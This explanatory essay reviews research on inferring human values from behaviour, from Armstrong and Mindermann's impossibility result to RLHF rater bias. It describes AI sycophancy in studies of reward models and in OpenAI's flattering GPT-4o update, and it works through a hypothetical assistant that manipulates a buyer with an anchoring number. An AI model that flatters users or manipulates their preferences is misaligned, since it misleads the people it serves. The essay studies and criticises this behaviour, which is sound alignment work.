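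The assumption is a reasonable first attempt, but it leads to mistakes in both directions. If a modeller passes on the wheel's number because it seemed to be a clue to the chocolate's quality, the number is evidence, but the assumption counts it as a preference. People also enjoy many things without noticing why. If a trace of sweetness makes someone like a wine more without their consciously considering it, the assumption counts a real preference as a bias.

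Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same approach to a game of Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he might have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact negatives of each other for this hand.

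Two versions of Alice can each be written as a short program. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who can read the program knows what Alice wants, even though both versions take the same action.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A programmer may have named one of them "card estimate", but variables in a brain have no labels. Philosophers call the problem of how internal symbols get their meaning the *symbol grounding* problem. Armstrong later proposed that an internal variable stands for something in the world if knowing the variable helps to predict that thing. He recognised that this invites overfitting, since a contrived enough combination of brain signals could track almost anything. Watching Alice play when she already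 knew Bob's hand would also help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting such behaviour already requires many normative assumptions.

### Why not ask people?

*Normative assumptions* considers the objection that people can say what they value. Most would say, for example, that a random number has no effect on what a keyboard is worth to them. People also lie, mislead and misjudge themselves, so a machine needs a way to identify which statements are true. It could be trained on a database of statements labelled true or false, but the labels would themselves be human statements. If other people did the labelling, the machine would be using their biases to assess the speaker's.

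In Armstrong's framework, a statement is just another action, and the example of the failed liar with the sword shows that even a consistent speaker can be interpreted in two ways. Armstrong thought a definition of human values based on many statements, and on further statements about which of those to trust, would be somewhat useful but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases. He preferred to teach a machine the main human emotions and narratives first and then have it interpret people's answers in those terms, though he conceded that this also relied on human answers.

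The objection is stronger than his reply allows. "People are usually right about whether a random number matters to them" is a short assumption, and it would break the keyboard tie. Testimony is less helpful when people deceive themselves or disagree, which is when a machine would most need guidance. Rohin Shah made a related point in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. A reader had suggested asking people how they wanted to live while they worked out their values, and learning the rest from the lives they chose. Shah replied that this assumes people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go, though he thought it better than most such assumptions. The reader answered that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his life to go, too.

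### Agents with no reward function to find

Some readers thought Armstrong was asking for something that doesn't exist. The reader with the retractable pen suggested that the framework didn't apply to the button-pressing agent in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. On this reader's account, a chess computer has a reward function because it predicts the results of its moves and picks the one that scores best. Treating anything else as if it had one is like describing the solar system with the Earth at the centre, which is always possible with enough epicycles.

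Armstrong replied by asking under what conditions the framework applies. He said many unexamined human values behave like his agent and its buttons, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant. He also thought chess programs were a less clear case, because a program that avoids losing its bishops might have the goal of keeping them, or it might have the goal of winning and a flaw that makes it overrate bishops.

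Armstrong told one reader that his own solution would rely on how an agent works inside, which is a considerable concession. If people have no single reward function in their heads, inference has nothing to recover, and the task is to construct something they would accept. Armstrong came to describe the task this way. When a reader of his 2019 research agenda remarked that a machine has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against, he replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a person's utility function rather than learning it.

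### The value learning debate

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considered how to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any series of observations. He thought this problem was far from solved. Better prediction leads only to better imitation, so Christiano called the model of people's mistakes "the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. He expected a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising to be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to maximise.

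Shah placed Christiano's essay just before Armstrong's in *Value Learning*, a series of posts on whether a machine could infer a utility function that is safe to maximise. He used the pair to argue that this goal was "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for". Armstrong, however, told a reader that he wanted to get round his own impossibility result, not abandon inverse reinforcement learning.

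*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, by Shah, lists ways to separate biases from preferences. Researchers can specify the mistakes people make, learn the mistakes from weaker assumptions, look inside the planner, or require that conclusions drawn from what people say and what they do mostly agree. Any simple model of human error will be wrong somewhere, so these approaches depend on the model not being too wrong. Even the modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want could mislead a machine. A commenter on the reposted *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* observed that if human actions were making a terrible future more likely for reasons nobody understood, a machine might infer that people wanted that future. Uncertainty about the utility function doesn't remove the difficulty either, because, as Shah notes, a machine that has learned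 all it can will maximise the average of the remaining candidates.

Armstrong's agenda, published in June 2019, starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons within a person's own mental models that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as wishing to be rich and not poor. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. A machine would collect them, weigh them by strength, adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, and combine them into one utility function. Armstrong later worked through a small example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, with an agent whose preferences were contradictory and incomplete.

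Nobody has most of the necessary comparisons in mind at any given time, so the machine would have to ask hypothetical questions. Armstrong wanted these kept short because a question can create the preference it asks about. Through anchoring, for example, mentioning a price in the question may change the answer. Another reader doubted that anyone knew how to extend a partial preference for happy experiences to every possible physical system, when nobody can say which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning couldn't do this. He gave his approach at least a 10 per cent chance of making a safe AI possible, and a 95 per cent chance of yielding ideas that would be very useful elsewhere.

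In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort, and also offer a way to need fewer assumptions. An observer who assumes resource rationality gives more weight to decisions that people reach after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption, unlike a simplicity prior, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It rules out the anti-rational reading. It would also favour reading the keyboard buyer as biased if the number influenced them less when they had more time to think, although someone could still invent a taste that faded at the same rate. Armstrong and Mindermann had mentioned the idea in 2018 and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that calling biases optimal for the environment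 in which humans evolved assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to stop treating inferred rewards as the target, except in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade values off against each other. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they need them, which fits the suggestion that the students in the anchoring experiment had no definite price for the keyboard. They propose that a general AI assistant instead follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

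Several later papers develop this view. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) examines economists' attempts to correct preferences for bias, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction, and finds that each attempt brings in a value judgement from outside the theory of preferences, which is very close to Armstrong's conclusion. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely assuming that behaviour reveals values without considering alternatives. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. *Position* (2026) goes furthest. It argues that AI should serve people's aspirations and not their flaws, and it puts a non-negotiable minimum standard first, acknowledging that this excludes a vast range of actual human preferences.

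*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by satisfied preferences may succeed by changing what people want. An assistant could easily do this to the keyboard buyer by reading out "99" before the sale. If the buyer's strange taste is real, this makes the keyboard worth $43.50 to the buyer, and the assistant has done the buyer a favour. If the buyer is biased, the assistant has cheated. Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by their own reward function, so applying their definition here requires first deciding which reward function is right. A rule for sales assistants could ban reading out the number without settling that question.

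Rules of this kind reduce the need to infer values but don't remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. An assistant that no longer reads out numbers must still decide whether a buyer who has already heard 90 would be better off buying the keyboard for $30.

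## Tests on simulated agents, people and deployed AI systems

Nobody can check an observer's estimate of what a keyboard is really worth to a buyer. Researchers get round this by simulating a buyer with a reward function and a bias they choose, then checking whether an inference method recovers that reward function from the simulated buyer's behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that real subjects are no substitute, because people have many biases at once and an experimenter who asked them for their reward functions would need assumptions about bias to interpret the answers. Simulations can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold and how badly it fails when they don't, but not which assumptions hold for people.

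### When the observer knows the bias

Inferring an agent's preferences is easiest when the observer already knows what kinds of mistake the agent can make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for two kinds, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a donut shop worth 10 is three steps away, and a vegetarian café worth 16 is five steps away. At the start, the café looks slightly better, at 2.67 against 2.5. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count for the full 10, while the café, two steps further on, counts for only 5.33. An agent who doesn't foresee this change sets out for the café but eats donuts, while one who does may take a longer road to avoid the shop.

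Evans and colleagues showed their program three trips, in which an agent ate donuts twice and once made a detour to the café. A model that allows only for noise infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as a random error. Their program put the probability that the agent prefers the café at 59 per cent. They asked 50 people the same question, and 54 per cent chose the café. In a sample that small, 54 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so the match between program and people is weak evidence.

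Their other experiments are more informative. In one, 120 people who had seen the agent go to the café on earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation of what it did next. In another, 71 people saw no earlier trips and didn't know how well the agent knew the area. They more often wrote that it had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open, or that it preferred the place where it ended up. People with different background information therefore inferred different values from the same walk.

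These results support Armstrong's warning about treating bias as noise, but they do not test his claim about identifiability, because the researchers supplied the list of possible biases and used human opinion as the standard of a good inference. A program whose inferences match human judgments has captured the judges' normative assumptions, whether or not those are correct.

Chan and colleagues tested whether bias destroys information about values. They simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the observer the correct model of each. In small random environments, the observer learned more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion.

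The keyboard buyer shows how this can happen. At a fixed price of $30, a rational buyer who values the keyboard at $25 refuses every time, so an observer learns only that the value is below $30. The anchored buyer starts buying once the number they hear passes 45. An observer who knows that this number has a weight of one quarter can solve 3/4(v) + 1/4(45) = 30 and find that v is $25.

Chan and colleagues ran a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching them told the observer almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if their reward function put enough weight on speed. On average, watching them gave the observer as much information as narrowing the four candidates to two.

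The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a biased agent was rational plus noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward because it has not looked far enough ahead to notice a large one. The observer then concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed noise.

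This limits the claim that bias is worse than noise. Both can be very informative when their form is known. The damage comes from not knowing the form, which is a much bigger problem for bias.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn an agent's biases as well as its reward, using a neural network as the planner. They added assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. That still allowed the sign flip, so they also had to assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows the agent's true reward in some of the tasks.

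Shah and colleagues' simulated agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of agent were an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. Each method's score was the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward function the method inferred. The method that assumed a perfect agent averaged 67.0 per cent, and the one that assumed a noisy agent averaged 79.7. Methods that learned the planner averaged 89.5 per cent when some rewards were known, and 86.4 per cent when the network started out as a near-optimal planner and then adjusted.

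The breakdown by agent partly contradicts the idea that bias is the bigger danger. An observer who assumed perfection still scored between 83 and 88 per cent on noiseless agents with biases, since most of them eventually reached the best square. The same observer scored only 8.5 per cent on an unbiased but noisy agent, so ignoring noise lowered the score far more than ignoring bias. But assuming noise was enough to raise the score on that agent to 90.7 per cent, while an observer who made the same assumption about noisy agents with hyperbolic discounting scored only about 75 to 77 per cent. Learning the planner from known rewards raised the score on those agents above 98 per cent. These results are close to Armstrong's original position that noise is manageable and bias is the remaining problem.

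Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and measured how well each method predicted an agent's moves. For the optimal agent, the methods' ranking by prediction is almost the reverse of their ranking by inferred reward.

| Observer's method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner and reward together, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn both, starting from a near-optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
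| Learn planner from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Use an exact planner that assumes optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The prediction scores need some caution because a square often has several equally good moves, and an observer can't know which one the agent will take. The first row is still very close to what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method with the fewest assumptions found the planner-reward pair that predicted best, but its reward function was nearly worthless. Of the four simulation studies in this section, this one most directly supports the claim that behaviour alone isn't enough.

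The last row discouraged Shah and colleagues, because switching from an exact planner to a neural network lost about ten points on the optimal agent, more than learning the bias usually gained. Later work has largely removed that obstacle. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples that paired the two. The network came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The paper also proves that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no method can do better on average, provided that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

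This moves the difficulty to choosing the labels. The network will learn to correct for anchoring if its training examples list the keyboard's value to an anchored buyer as $25, but it will learn equally well that the buyer's taste changes with the number if the examples are labeled that way. Experimenters can set the rewards in a game and so know the right labels, but a network trained on games is useful elsewhere only if people make the same mistakes there. Shah and colleagues themselves thought people probably have different biases in different tasks.

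### How accurate must the model of a person be?

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes about values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

The discouraging result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the pressure on a throttle. For any set of observations, and any gap between the observer's model and the person's true behaviour, however small, there is a possible person within that gap whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer recorded. These changes are so narrow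 that they barely alter the person's overall behaviour, but they largely determine what the observer infers. Hong and colleagues thought a real person was unlikely to be like this, which seems right.

For the encouraging result, they assumed that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

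(2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

The same is true of the keyboard example. If the average offer is $31.25 and the average anchor number is 50, an observer who thinks the anchor's weight is 0.20 instead of 0.25 will infer a value of (31.25 − 10)/0.80, or about $26.56. That estimate is off by $1.56, compared with $6.25 if the observer ignores the anchor.

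Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a model to imitate their play. As they shifted the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the observer's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

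This limits Armstrong's pessimism, because it suggests that a roughly correct account of a bias is useful. But it doesn't help distinguish the two keyboard buyers, because Hong and colleagues assumed that the right model, given the data, picks out a single best reward, and said that they were setting identifiability aside. Calculating D also requires knowing the true reward. They knew it because they had placed the landing pad, but an observer of ordinary life has no equivalent way to know it.

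People also make mistakes that fade as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that what an observer can recover from a learner depends on what the observer assumes about the learning. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero, the observer can eventually find the best option by copying the learner's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to find how much better that option is than the others. If the learner settles into noise of a known form, the observer can also infer the sizes of the rewards, up to a fixed baseline, from how often the learner chooses each option. A mistake that eventually disappears is thus much less of a problem than the keyboard buyer's, which would recur forever, but the observer still has to assume a model of the error.

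### Why more raters do not remove a shared tilt

Developers of language models face a version of this problem whenever they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula treats raters as rational apart from random noise and converts the share who prefer a reply into a difference in reward, as in the example of tea and coffee.

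Suppose 60 per cent of all possible raters would prefer a flattering reply to an honest one. A sample of 100 raters will usually land within about ten percentage points of that figure, and a sample of 10,000 within about one. As more raters are added, random disagreement matters less and the estimate settles on 60 per cent, which the formula converts to an advantage of about 0.4 units for flattery. The raters may really value the flattering reply by that much more. Or they may value the honest reply by 0.6 units more, while praise biases their ratings by one unit toward flattery. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so adding raters can't show which is correct.

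*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which people rate can shift their combined preferences, and so bias the learned reward, even if each person works independently. It claims only that this is plausible and testable.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, compared errors that cancel out with errors that mostly favour one answer. They used questions designed to provoke known biases, such as anchoring, and simulated raters who marked the biased answer as better a set fraction of the time. Before training, their language model answered 42.4 per cent of the questions correctly. After ordinary training with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, it answered 47.9 per cent correctly. With three biased labels for every correct one, that fell to 1.8 per cent.

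They then had a second language model estimate how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and gave the suspicious labels less weight. A correct label outweighs three biased ones only if it has more than three times the weight of each. With this correction, the model trained on three-to-one data scored 67.6 per cent.

How well the correction worked depended on how reliably the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, it rose by at most one point. On some types the judge consistently mistook the sound answer for the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per type to find these cases and reverse its scores. They had to supply the information about which answer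 was biased from outside, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. They also acknowledged that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Its theorems assume unlimited data, which removes sampling noise, yet the bias towards agreement remains. If raters favour agreement strongly enough on average, the reward model learns to favour it too, and training then makes the language model agree more often.

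Shapira and colleagues tested existing reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

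One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a false belief. This would probably work, but somebody has to tell the system which beliefs are false. They can often check questions of fact in an encyclopedia, but no reference book covers how much encouragement a person should get about a business plan.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this problem after updating GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

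The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

It does show how little the ratings helped to detect the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

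A larger trial would have estimated users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they were right to approve. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a shortage of raters was unlikely to be the problem. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this, but users who press thumbs-up in their own conversations are rating replies to their own prompts.

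OpenAI identified the flattery as an error by using a standard from outside the ratings. The expert testers had in mind its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. User feedback after the launch also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, but OpenAI still had to decide that these reactions counted for more than the earlier approval. Someone who thought users simply value flattery could have interpreted the same thumbs-up data as a success.

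OpenAI said in its first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This remedy is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption much like Armstrong's about regret, that people's later judgements are a better guide to their values than their first reactions. Developers now also train models on written principles, as Anthropic does with *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), so the people who write those principles, and not only raters, help decide what counts as a mistake.
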